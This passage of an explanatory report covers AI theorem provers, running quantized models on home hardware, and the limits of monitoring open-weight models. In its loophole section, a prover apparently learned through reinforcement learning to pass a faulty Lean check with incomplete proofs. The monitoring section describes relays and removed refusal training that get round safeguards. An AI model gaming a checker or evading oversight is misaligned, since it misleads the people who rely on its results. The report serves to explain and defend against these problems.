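| 7B, reasoning | 4,489 | 58.6% | 75.6% | 79.9% | 82.0% | 11 |
| 671B, reasoning | 6,752 | 61.9% | 82.4% | 86.6% | 88.9% | 49 |

DeepSeek-Prover-V2's best score on MiniF2F, 88.9 per cent, was a record. The previous best, from a 72-billion-weight model called Kimina-Prover, was 80.7 per cent with the same number of attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved only half of the 20 IMO problems in the test set.

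Lean identifies any correct proof automatically, so a smaller model can make up for its size by making thousands of attempts per problem. The 7B version with 8,192 attempts did about as well as the 671B version with 32. At the average lengths in the table, the 7B version generates roughly 37 million tokens per problem and the 671B version roughly 216,000.

In reasoning mode, the gap between the two sizes grows from 3.3 points for one attempt to 6.8 for 32, but is only 6.9 for 8,192. Ren and colleagues write that the gap widens considerably with more attempts, which their figures support only up to 32. The larger model has a clearer advantage on undergraduate mathematics. It solved 37.1 per cent of the problems in ProofNet, a set from university textbooks, compared with 29.6 per cent for the 7B version.

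The team also formalized 15 AIME problems in algebra and number theory. The 671B prover solved six, and the 7B version solved one. DeepSeek-V3, answering in English, got eight right when the team took its most common answer from 16 attempts. Ren and colleagues conclude that the gap between informal and formal mathematics is closing. The comparison is loose because DeepSeek-V3 had to find each answer, while the prover was given the correct answer and had up to 512 attempts to prove it.

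On PutnamBench, the 7B model solved 23 problems in direct mode, more than twice as many as when it reasoned first, and more than the 671B model solved in direct mode. In every other comparison in the table, the models did better when they reasoned first, and the larger model did better than the smaller one.

### A loophole in the checking software

The small model solved 13 Putnam problems that the large model had not. Its proofs often used a function called Cardinal.toNat, which turns the size of a set into an ordinary number. Ren and colleagues described this as a skill that the small model had discovered through reinforcement learning, and their appendix prints two of the proofs.

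On 1 May 2025, a user who had been running the 7B model locally wrote in the *DeepSeek-Prover V2* thread on Zulip, the Lean community's chat forum, that neither proof seemed to work. One of them is about a square grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, but the proof never uses the orthogonality, and at the decisive step it contains only the command "apply?". Another user ran both proofs in the version of Lean that DeepSeek had used and found them incomplete.

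The command "apply?" makes Lean search Mathlib for a theorem that would finish the current goal. If the search fails, Lean fills the gap with "sorry" and should issue a warning. Rute (2025), a participant in the discussion, explains in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* why the warning did not appear. In Lean 4.9.0, combining "apply?" with a certain kind of jump between types, which Cardinal.toNat can cause, triggered a fault in the front end, the part of Lean that reads the user's text. Lean then gave no warning, did not record the theorem and never passed it to the kernel. DeepSeek's checking program apparently accepted the proof because Lean had reported no problems.

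The trick doesn't depend on the problem. Rute wrote a "proof" of the same form for the claim that any two natural numbers are equal.

This is an example of reward hacking, in which training makes a model better at earning the reward without making it better at the task. GRPO quickly reinforces exploits that a model finds by accident. If one attempt in 32 passes the checker through a loophole and the rest fail, its advantage is about +5.6, the largest possible for a group of that size. The developers then mistook the use of the loophole for mathematical insight, even though formal proof offers one of the clearest rewards in AI training.

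Lean users disagreed about what was to blame. Rute at first stressed that a model had found a bug in Lean. The mathematician Patrick Massot replied that the main fault was in DeepSeek's pipeline, which did not confirm that the kernel had accepted each proof. Massot's argument is stronger because the kernel worked correctly and newer versions of Lean had already fixed the bug in the front end.

The fault had little effect on the headline results. Users who searched DeepSeek's published MiniF2F proofs found "apply?" in only one, which was in the half of the set used for training, so the fault does not affect the 88.9 per cent result. The PutnamBench results were more doubtful, and the benchmark's developer began checking DeepSeek's proofs individually. In later accounts, the large model solved 47 problems instead of 49. The small model's 13 extra problems should not count as solved without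 a fresh check. InfoQ (2025) also reported that Elliot Glazer, the lead mathematician at Epoch AI, questioned both the Putnam proofs and some of the formal problem statements.

Kripner and Straka's own prover had a problem similar to DeepSeek's, but with a different cause. It found 12 false proofs that an older version of the REPL, a common Lean interface, accepted in its step-by-step mode because the interface did not send the result of each tactic to the kernel. The REPL's developers fixed this in April 2025 by checking the whole proof after every step, but the new check could reject correct proofs that split into branches. Kripner and Straka check only the part that each tactic adds, then run every finished proof through Lean separately.

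Rute recommends several checks together:

- compiling the complete file in Lean
- listing the axioms that the proof depends on, which should include only Lean's three standard ones
- running the stored proof through the kernel again with a separate tool
- comparing the theorem with the original statement, in case the model has changed it

The second check would have caught DeepSeek's false proofs, because Lean would have reported that the theorem did not exist. Another user urged developers to apply the strictest checks during and after training, since a model that explores long enough will find a way past weaker ones.

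### Errors in the problem statement

A proof can be correct even when the problem was stated wrongly. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n², but one version of this problem in MiniF2F had a misplaced bracket. As a result, the statement to prove was that adding 1 to the sum of the first n even numbers, starting from 0, gives n², which is true only for n = 1. Ren and colleagues corrected this and two other statements.

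Lean users found two kinds of errors in ProverBench, the set of 325 formalized problems that DeepSeek published with its model. Some problems are false as stated, which lowers a prover's score because no proof exists. Others have contradictory assumptions, which raises the score. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a prover can "solve" these problems by deriving one.

Some mistakes come from Lean's conventions. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers and division by zero as 0, so a formula that looks right to a mathematician may mean something else in Lean. Rute suggests checking the smallest cases, checking for missing conditions, and using AI models to look for false or contradictory problems.

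*ProofGate*, a tool for auditing published provers, separates these problems into three questions: whether the proof is genuine, whether the formal statement matches the intended one, and whether the problem is trivial because its assumptions conflict. It combines checks for all three into one score. The kernel checks only part of the first. Someone still has to read the formal statement, but that usually takes much less time than reading the proof.

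### Provers in late 2026

PutnamBench went from very hard to completely solved in about 16 months. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2025) page reported that it had solved 637 of 672 problems in December 2025, and the 2026 version reports all 672 as of 25 August. These are the company's own figures. On average, a solution took about six hours and cost $74, or roughly $50,000 for the whole set. The most expensive problem cost $1,469.

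The table compares the main results. The figures for the newer systems come from their developers and from Kripner and Straka's survey of the field. The systems had very different computing budgets, so small differences in their results mean little.

| Prover | Date | MiniF2F test | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, 671B | April 2025 | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) | 49 of 658 (1,024 attempts) |
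| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% | 331 of 660 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | August 2025 | 88.1% (32 attempts) | 86 of 660 (64 attempts) |
| BFS-Prover-V2, 32B | September 2025 | 86.1% | – |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | – | 88% |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | – | 672 of 672 |
| NanoProof, 1B | October 2026 | 50.8% (16 attempts) | – |

Goedel-Prover-V2, an open-weight model, came close to DeepSeek's best MiniF2F score with only 32 attempts and about a twentieth as many weights. Open provers that a strong home computer might run are therefore about as good on this test as DeepSeek's flagship of April 2025, but they are far behind the best systems on harder problems.

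ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) explains much of the recent progress. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 writes a whole proof before Lean checks it. Seed-Prover 1.5 is an agent that proves one intermediate claim at a time, stores those Lean accepts, searches Mathlib for useful theorems and runs small Python programs to test ideas. On its own, this agent solved 359 of the 660 Putnam problems.

The full system adds two models, arranged much like DeepSeek's. One writes a proof in ordinary language, and the other turns it into a Lean sketch with "sorry" in the gaps. The agent then tries to prove or disprove each claim. If it can do neither, the system divides the claim further, and if it disproves the claim, the system revises the sketch. This raised the score to 88 per cent. The system also solved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam within nine hours, which is better evidence than the benchmark because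 those problems were too new to be in its training data. It solved a third of FATE-X, a set of problems at or above the level of doctoral exams.

NanoProof scores much lower, but Kripner and Straka built it so that others could rebuild it from the beginning, and they published its training data, code and weights. Most open provers start from a general model whose training texts are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether those texts included the test problems. NanoProof has a billion weights and took less than three days to train on a few processors. It searches for a proof one tactic at a time and uses Lean to check each step.

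With PutnamBench solved, developers have moved to harder problems. Lean's own leaderboard for AI systems includes theorems from research mathematics. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranked first on it in September 2026, with 264 solved.

General models can write Lean proofs themselves, since a proof is a kind of text, and they can also plan proofs for a specialist model. BFS-Prover-V2's score on MiniF2F rose from 86.1 to 95.1 per cent when Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning.

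General models have also become good at writing proofs in ordinary language, which raises doubts about whether formal proof is worth the extra computation. The Seed-Prover 1.5 paper notes that another DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-Math-V2, wrote nearly perfect informal solutions to the 2024 Putnam, while Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved 56 per cent of PutnamBench formally, using about 500 processor-days per problem. The paper argues that formal proofs are still useful because they remove the risk of hidden errors and provide a reliable reward for training. Removing that risk matters more as proofs get longer and fewer people can check them.

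### Trusting an answer without trusting the model

The main safety benefit of a checked proof is that users can rely on the theorem without knowing how a downloaded model was trained or whether its weights have since been altered. Users have no comparable test for most other model outputs, such as medical advice or document summaries.

Checking proofs by computer works only if the model cannot influence the check. In the Zulip discussion, one developer warned that a model with full control of a Lean file can cheat by adding new axioms. Lean files can also contain programs that run while Lean reads them. The user should therefore set the statement to be proved and the permitted axioms in advance, and run the check in an isolated environment. A prover that runs its own Python code, as Seed-Prover 1.5 does, needs the same isolation.

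Provers could also make software safer. In formal verification, a developer writes down what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program does it for every possible input, whereas ordinary tests cover only the inputs someone tried. Kripner and Straka mention existing work on cryptography and blockchain software. They expect that as AI writes more code, human review will become the bottleneck and formal proofs will filter out faulty code. Provers that are cheap to run would help most with code that many other programs depend on, such as encryption libraries.

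Misstated specifications are as much of a problem here as misstated theorems. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. For a large system, writing a complete specification can be harder than writing the program, and many goals, such as not helping a criminal, have no precise formal version. Proof checking can therefore make particular outputs and components reliable, but it cannot show that a general-purpose model is safe.

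### The misuse risk of a specialist prover

Writing Lean proofs doesn't necessarily make the 671B version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 less dangerous than a model that answers any question. DeepSeek made it from the general model DeepSeek-V3, which had already gained a broad knowledge of science and programming in pre-training. Fine-tuning on proofs changes what the model tends to write, but there is no reason to assume that it erases that knowledge. Ren and colleagues describe neither refusal training nor tests with harmful requests, so their paper gives no evidence on whether the model is less dangerous.

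Even so, the additional risk is probably small. DeepSeek had already published DeepSeek-V3, so anyone who wanted a general assistant had little reason to recover one from a prover. The risk could be much greater if a company built a specialist on an unpublished general model and then released the weights. Users could then infer little from the label "theorem prover" about what the model could do after more fine-tuning.

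NanoProof is a better example of a specialized model with low misuse risk. It was trained from scratch on Lean proofs and mathematical text, some of it containing code, and each proof step is limited to 24 tokens. It has little general knowledge to misuse, but it is also far weaker than provers built on large general models.

The ability to prove things about software could also be misused. A failed proof can reveal an input that breaks the program, which helps an attacker as much as a defender. But defenders have an advantage, since they usually have the source code and know what the program is supposed to do.

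## What hardware these models need

A computer's memory size limits how large a model it can run, and its memory speed limits how fast the model generates text. Most home computers have too little memory for these models in their original form, so people usually run quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits. Quantized models of up to about 35 billion weights run on a single gaming graphics card, but the strongest open models of 2026 are much too large for one.

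### Memory for the weights

Developers usually publish each weight as a 16-bit number. A byte has 8 bits, so the memory for the weights is:

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Phi-4-reasoning has 14 billion weights, so it needs 14 × 16 ÷ 8 = 28 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, or 7 GB at 4 bits.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
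| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 28 GB | 7 GB |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 60 GB | 15 GB |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 64 GB | 16 GB |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, large version | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB |

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts because they keep some parts of the model at 16 bits and also contain the numbers needed to decode the rest. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reduced two 32-billion-weight models to 3 bits per weight. Each took up about 14.5 GB, compared with 12 GB by the formula.

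### Memory for the chain of thought

A reasoning model also needs memory for the text it has already written, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. A model processes a token in a series of layers, and in each layer it computes lists of numbers called keys and values. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. The software stores these lists in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The size of the cache is:

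bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

For each token, the cache stores one key and one value for every key-value head in every layer. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and the head size is the length of that list. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 8 key-value heads. With a head size of 128 and 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each), one token takes up 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. At 32,768 tokens the cache reaches 4.8 GB, which is more than the model's weights take up at 4 bits.

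In a short chat of 2,000 tokens, the same cache would take 0.3 GB. At Qwen3-8B's maximum of 128K (131,072) tokens, it would take 19.3 GB, more than the model's 16-bit weights. A machine with enough memory for simple questions can therefore run out when the model reasons at length about a hard problem.

The size of the cache also depends on the model's design. Qwen3-30B-A3B has only 4 key-value heads and needs 3.2 GB for 32,768 tokens, while Qwen3-32B needs 8.6 GB. Both have a head size of 128. When several attempts run at once, each needs its own cache because each has its own text. Eight full-length attempts with Qwen3-8B would need 39 GB for their caches.

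Software can quantize the cache too. With 4-bit caches and the best method for each model, Liu and colleagues found almost no loss in models with 14 and 32 billion weights, and a loss of 1.7 points in one with 7 billion. But a method that worked well on the larger models reduced the 7-billion-weight model's average score from 63.3 to 6.3, because a few unusually large numbers in that model made the rounding inaccurate.

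### How fast a model can write

To write one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory. This sets a ceiling on speed for a single conversation:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read per second. Suppose a laptop reads 100 GB per second. Qwen3-32B at 4 bits has 16 GB of weights and uses all of them for each token, so the laptop can generate at most about 6 tokens per second. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion weights per token, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits, so the laptop can generate at most about 67 tokens per second.

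This difference matters most for long reasoning. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) reports that the thinking version of Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about 18,600 tokens of reasoning per AIME problem. At the ceiling speeds above, that much text would take under 5 minutes with Qwen3-30B-A3B and about 50 minutes with Qwen3-32B.

All 15 GB of Qwen3-30B-A3B must still be in memory, almost as much as for Qwen3-32B. Sokhansanj (2025) explains in *Local AI Governance* that software can partly get around this by keeping part of a mixture-of-experts model in a graphics card's fast, expensive memory and the rest in the computer's much cheaper ordinary memory.

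The large DeepSeek prover runs slowly from ordinary memory. It is built on DeepSeek-V3, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, or 18.5 GB at 4 bits per weight. A computer with enough ordinary memory to hold the prover could write about 5 tokens per second if it reads that memory at 100 GB per second. At that speed, an average proof attempt in reasoning mode would take about 21 minutes, and 32 attempts, one after another, would take about 11 hours.

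Actual speeds are well below the ceiling. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned blog, gives rough figures for the RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022 that reads about 1,000 GB per second. A dense Qwen model with 27 billion weights ran at 30 to 40 tokens per second at 4 bits, compared with a ceiling of about 74. A mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active, ran at 100 to 120, compared with a ceiling of more than 600. The wider gap for the mixture-of-experts model makes sense because the processor also has to read the cache, choose experts and do the calculations, and this work takes up a larger share of the time when there are few weights to read.

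The ceiling applies to one stream of text at a time. A server can read a weight once and use it for many users' requests, which makes a hosted model cheaper per token than the same model on a home computer with one user.

### How quantization works

In the simplest form of quantization, the software rounds each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values:

1. It divides the weights into groups, often of 128, and finds the smallest and largest weight in each group.
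2. It divides the distance between them by 2ᵇ − 1, where b is the number of bits. The result is the step between neighbouring values.
3. It divides each weight by the step, rounds to a whole number and shifts the result so that it lies between 0 and 2ᵇ − 1. The file stores this whole number.
4. When the model runs, the software reverses the shift and multiplies by the step to get an approximate weight.

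Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. At 4 bits there are 16 possible values, and the step is 0.75 ÷ 15 = 0.05. A weight of 0.17 is 3.4 steps from zero, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.15 instead. With fewer bits the error can grow quickly:

| Bits | Possible values | Step | Value used for 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.003 | 0.171 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.107 | 0.214 |
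| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

One extreme weight makes the step larger for its whole group, which is why the groups are small. Better methods also account for how the model uses its weights. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer and rounds the weights so that each layer's output stays close to the original. AWQ finds the weights that most affect the output and rounds those more carefully. Both methods need to run a small sample of text through the model, but neither retrains it.

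### Losses in reasoning accuracy

Quantizing a model to 8 bits barely reduces its accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on mathematics, science and programming. With 8 bits for the weights, the cache and the intermediate results, the best quantization method lowered scores by less than one point at every model size.

The loss is small at 4 bits, but at 3 bits it depends heavily on model size. The table shows the same study's average scores on five benchmarks, using the better of GPTQ and AWQ in each case.

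| Size of distilled model | 16 bits | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

For a given amount of memory, a large model stored at few bits per weight is usually a better choice than a smaller model stored at more. Two 32-billion-weight models at 3 bits took up about as much memory as a 7-billion-weight model at 16 bits and scored around 17 points higher in programming.

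Losses are larger on hard problems than the averages suggest. Liu and colleagues found that they could be up to four times as large on competition mathematics as on primary-school problems. The type of training may matter too. At 3 bits, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on AIME problems, compared with about 10 for a distilled model of the same size. This comparison covers only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence for how the distilled and reinforcement-trained Qwen3 models compare.

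Lian and colleagues tested newer models, including later versions of two Qwen3 models. The ranges below cover several quantization methods, but not plain rounding. The scores are averages over six reasoning benchmarks.

| Model | Bits | Average score | Change in length of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 72.5 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 | 70.7 to 73.2 | +5% to +12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 45.7 to 67.1 | +25% to +292% |
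| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16 | 74.8 | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4 | 74.1 to 77.3 | +4% to +14% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 64.4 to 74.7 | +19% to +60% |

Plain rounding to 4 bits lowered Qwen3-4B's average to 61.2, so a careless conversion can do more damage than a careful one with fewer bits. The results for Phi-4-reasoning-plus are less clear. At 4 bits, it solved 16 to 18 of the 30 AIME problems instead of 22, but did better on graduate-level science questions. The study ran each test only once, and a formatting problem gave Phi a score of zero on one programming test even at 16 bits.

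3-bit weights also reduced performance on tasks that require using tools over several steps. On a test of this skill, Qwen3-4B scored 52.1 per cent at 16 bits, 50.9 at 4 bits and 31.4 at 3 bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B fell less, from 55.9 per cent at 16 bits to 54.1 at 4 bits and 47.3 at 3 bits.

Two bits per weight are too few for small models quantized with ordinary methods. *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports average scores of 61.2, 55.5 and 41.6 at 4, 3 and 2 bits for MobileLLM-1B, a model without reasoning training. Guessing would score about 35 on these multiple-choice tests. Larger models may lose less accuracy. Sokhansanj cites quantized versions of DeepSeek-R1 that ran on high-end consumer hardware with results "at least qualitatively comparable to the original", but an impression of quality is much weaker evidence than a benchmark.

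### Longer reasoning after quantization

Quantization can also make a model write more before it answers, which can cancel the gain in speed. Four-bit weights take a quarter as long to read as 16-bit ones, so the model could run up to four times as fast, but Lian and colleagues measured only 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second. On one set of reasoning problems, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds in total and the 16-bit version took 285. Much of the extra text was the model rechecking or restating earlier steps.

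Liu and colleagues had found that reasoning lengthened only below 4 bits. The disagreement is small, since the two studies used different models and the increases at 4 bits are modest with good quantization methods. The evidence is consistent at 3 bits. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that quantizing a 1.5-billion-weight model to 3 bits doubled its reasoning on programming problems from 19,100 to 38,800 tokens and reduced its accuracy from 17.5 to 4.5 per cent. The paper proposes that the extra reasoning itself causes some of the errors.

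Asking a quantized model to be brief is not a reliable way to fix long reasoning, because it can reduce accuracy. An instruction not to restate things shortened the 4-bit Qwen3-4B's reasoning by 30 per cent on a programming test, but accuracy fell from 90 to 81 per cent. Changing the sample text used for quantization helped more. When Lian and colleagues quantized Qwen3-4B to 3 bits using worked mathematics instead of Wikipedia articles, its average accuracy rose from 28 to 65 per cent and its reasoning shrank from 30,000 to 12,000 tokens. Two files with the same model name and number of bits can therefore perform very differently, and most home users download a file that somebody else has quantized.

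### Which machines can run which models

The table shows which 4-bit models fit on typical machines, based on the memory formula with room left for the cache. A phone or laptop also needs some of its memory for other programs.

| Machine | Typical memory | Models that fit at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8–16 GB | Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B and 4B (up to 2 GB) |
| Laptop | 16–32 GB | Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-reasoning; with 32 GB, also Qwen3-30B-A3B |
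| One gaming graphics card | 24–32 GB | Qwen3-30B-A3B; with 32 GB, also Qwen3-32B with long reasoning |
| Workstation | 64–256 GB | gpt-oss with 120 billion weights (60 GB); with more than 128 GB, Qwen3-235B-A22B (118 GB) |
| Rented server with eight data-centre chips | 640 GB | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 671 billion weights (336 GB) |

The cache matters when choosing a card. Qwen3-32B's 4-bit weights fit easily into 24 GB, but the cache for 32,768 tokens of reasoning brings the total to about 25 GB. The owner of a 24 GB card can limit the length of the reasoning or quantize the cache.

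The graphics card is usually the most expensive part of a home system. In August 2025, Epoch AI put the price of Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, at under $2,500. Hardware prices change quickly, and this one excludes the rest of the computer. People who already own a recent laptop can start with a smaller model at no extra cost, and those who only occasionally need a large model can rent a server by the hour.

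GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the strongest open models of mid-2026, do not fit on a phone, a laptop or a single consumer graphics card. At 4 bits, a 32 GB card could hold at most 64 billion weights, which would leave no room for a cache, and open flagships have hundreds of billions or trillions. Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 2.4 trillion weights, would need 1,200 GB, nearly twice the memory of the server in the table. Some models sold as small are also too large. Intelligibberish left DeepSeek V4-Flash out of its ranking for home computers because it needs at least 33 GB to run, and several cards to run at usable quality.

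Ollama and llama.cpp are the usual programs for running models on personal computers, while vLLM, which is also free, is more common on servers and machines with powerful graphics cards. Researchers use the same programs. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 2 to 32 billion weights, running a 27-billion-weight Qwen model at 8 bits in vLLM and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss at 4 bits in Ollama. llama.cpp offers many quantization formats, and *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) compares them on one 8-billion-weight model from Meta.

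### How long frontier performance takes to reach a home computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on a single top gaming card matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had listed no newer estimate for consumer cards.

Epoch used four measures: two sets of exam questions, the combined index from Artificial Analysis, and LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. On the combined index, the July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 and OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 52, a lag of almost eight months. The Qwen model was still behind o1 on the other three measures. A lag in months can also make the gap in performance look small. GPT-5, released just over a week after this Qwen model, scored 69 on the combined index.

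Epoch AI says the caveat about tuning for benchmarks applies especially to small models, so their lag in everyday use may be longer. The measured lag is already longer than the four months Epoch AI found in 2026 for open models of any size, although the two estimates use different tests and periods. Qwen 3.5 Flash later matched a closed model from six months earlier, which suggests that the 2025 range still held in early 2026.

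Estimates for phones are less reliable. The investor Tunguz wrote in 2026 that Google's Gemma 4 E4B runs entirely on a phone and matches GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. His comparison uses HumanEval, an old set of short programming problems. A model can do well on it without matching GPT-4o's general knowledge.

After a closed model first shows a dangerous skill, developers and governments may have six months to a year to prepare before a model that can run on a gaming graphics card reaches a similar score. They have less time before a flagship open-weight model does, but running one takes a much more expensive machine or a rented server.

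The warning period could be longer for complex work. In *The Desktop Frontier*, a talk to AI engineers, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a single RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model from about three months earlier, so his forecast implies a lag of nearly two years, about twice the upper end of Epoch's range. The estimates may differ because exam questions, which make up much of Epoch's evidence, are easier for a small model than long tasks with many steps.

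## Why use on private machines is hard to monitor or stop

A company that hosts a model handles every request on its own servers, so it can check its customers, screen what they write and close their accounts. Someone who runs a model at home sends the developer nothing. Outsiders can still count downloads, rented servers and machines left open to the internet. These counts give a fair idea of how widely open models have spread, but they reveal very little about what people do with them.

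### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a virologist asks a hosted model to help write a grant application for experiments that would make a virus spread more easily. The company that runs the model can act at seven points:

1. To open an account, the customer gives contact details and usually pays, and the company can turn away people from countries it does not serve.
2. A classifier, a separate model trained to recognise dangerous topics, screens the request and can block it.
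3. The company can keep logs, which let its staff read earlier conversations and look for related accounts.
4. A classifier can also screen the answer and stop it partway.
5. Usage limits cap the number of requests, and the company can reserve its strongest models for customers it has checked.
6. If the company finds misuse, it can suspend the account.
7. The company can correct or withdraw the model for all its customers at once.

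In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an April update of GPT-4o and restored the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month and could not have been withdrawn.

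Companies close accounts on a large scale. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of the year, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. The totals don't show how many people were behind the accounts or what they had done. Anthropic also received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, so banning accounts locks out some legitimate users.

### What monitoring caught at Anthropic

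The virologist's request resembles a real one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which researchers used the company's Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The researchers proposed experiments to make the virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The application described them as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute.

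Anthropic found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform sent its traffic through computers in the United States and used a service that stores no data, which hid the content of the conversations. It also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed other AI companies and government authorities, but the platform's operator regained access within days.

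In another case, screening limited the help a researcher could get. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, the researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones. Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical.

The classifiers allowed other requests. Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project focused on weakening a virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. They also did little to stop two researchers who redesigned toxins, because Anthropic had built them mainly to keep novices from making known weapons.

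Outsiders cannot check these accounts, because Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions, countries and biological agents. The company does not claim that the scientists intended harm. It chose the cases because they were notable, and nobody knows how many similar users it missed. The chikungunya case is still good evidence that monitoring is useful, because one blocked request led investigators to a network.

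### The same request on a private machine

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it on a computer with no internet connection, and the developer never learns that a conversation took place. The developer can publish filters along with the weights, but Casper and colleagues point out that users can easily switch the filters off.

The table compares who controls each point. It includes an open model on a rented server, because large open models usually run that way.

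| Point of control | Hosted model | Open model on a rented server | Open model on a private machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Model's operator | Cloud company | Nobody |
| Screening of requests and answers | Model's operator | Customer, who may choose to have none | User, who may choose to have none |
| Logs of conversations | Model's operator, unless the contract rules them out | Customer; the cloud company has billing and network records | User |
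| Usage limits | Model's operator | Cloud company limits computing time | Only the speed of the hardware |
| Suspension | Model's operator | Cloud company can shut down the server | Nobody |
| Correction or withdrawal | Model's operator, for everyone | Customer | User |

On the private machine, only the model's own refusal training is left, and users can remove that too.

A consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. The finished system runs language models on its own premises, partly to write dossiers on people's phone numbers. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which interrupted the design work but did not affect the system already in use.

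This case is unusual because the consultant used a hosted model while building the software. If the consultant had written it with an open model, Anthropic would have had no account to ban and probably would not have known about the project. WYSU (2026) reported that it is difficult to know fully how people use models that need no internet connection.

### What download counts show

Most people get open models from a hub, a website where anyone can publish weights for others to download. The largest is Hugging Face. Nvidia, which has agreed to buy it, says it has more than 3 million models and 18 million users.

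In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Sokhansanj used the hub's public records to study models whose makers had probably weakened or removed the safeguards. His program searched for 18 keywords, such as "uncensored" and "jailbreak", and filtered out models that do not generate text. By 9 September 2025, it had found:

- 8,608 repositories, or online folders that usually hold one model each
- 1,303 accounts that hosted them
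- 43.1 million downloads, not counting 837 repositories for which Hugging Face gave no figure.

These repositories made up about 0.4 per cent of the more than 2 million models on the hub. Together they had only slightly more downloads than one ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had 38.4 million.

Most downloads come from a few accounts. The top five accounted for 60.6 per cent and the top 20 for 85.8 per cent. One account, apparently run by a single person, hosted 1,593 of the repositories. The people modifying the models also shift towards popular ones. Qwen's share of the modified models rose from 16.6 per cent before March 2025 to 32.1 per cent afterwards, while the share of Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5 to 1.4 per cent.

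Most of the models are small enough to run at home. The most common size was about 8 billion weights, and more than half of the repositories used GGUF, a file format suited to consumer hardware. This suggests that the makers intended the models for home use, but it doesn't show where people ran them.

Download counts are a poor measure of users. Someone who fetches a model onto a new rented server every day for a month adds about 30 downloads, while a company that downloads it once and serves it to 10,000 customers adds one. Many repositories also require no login, so the hub may not have the downloader's name.

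The keyword search can also count the wrong models and miss the right ones. One of its terms was "roleplay", which could match a model for interactive fiction that may still have its safeguards. The search would also miss a modified model whose name contains none of the terms. The 8,608 repositories are therefore a rough estimate of how many such models people had published.

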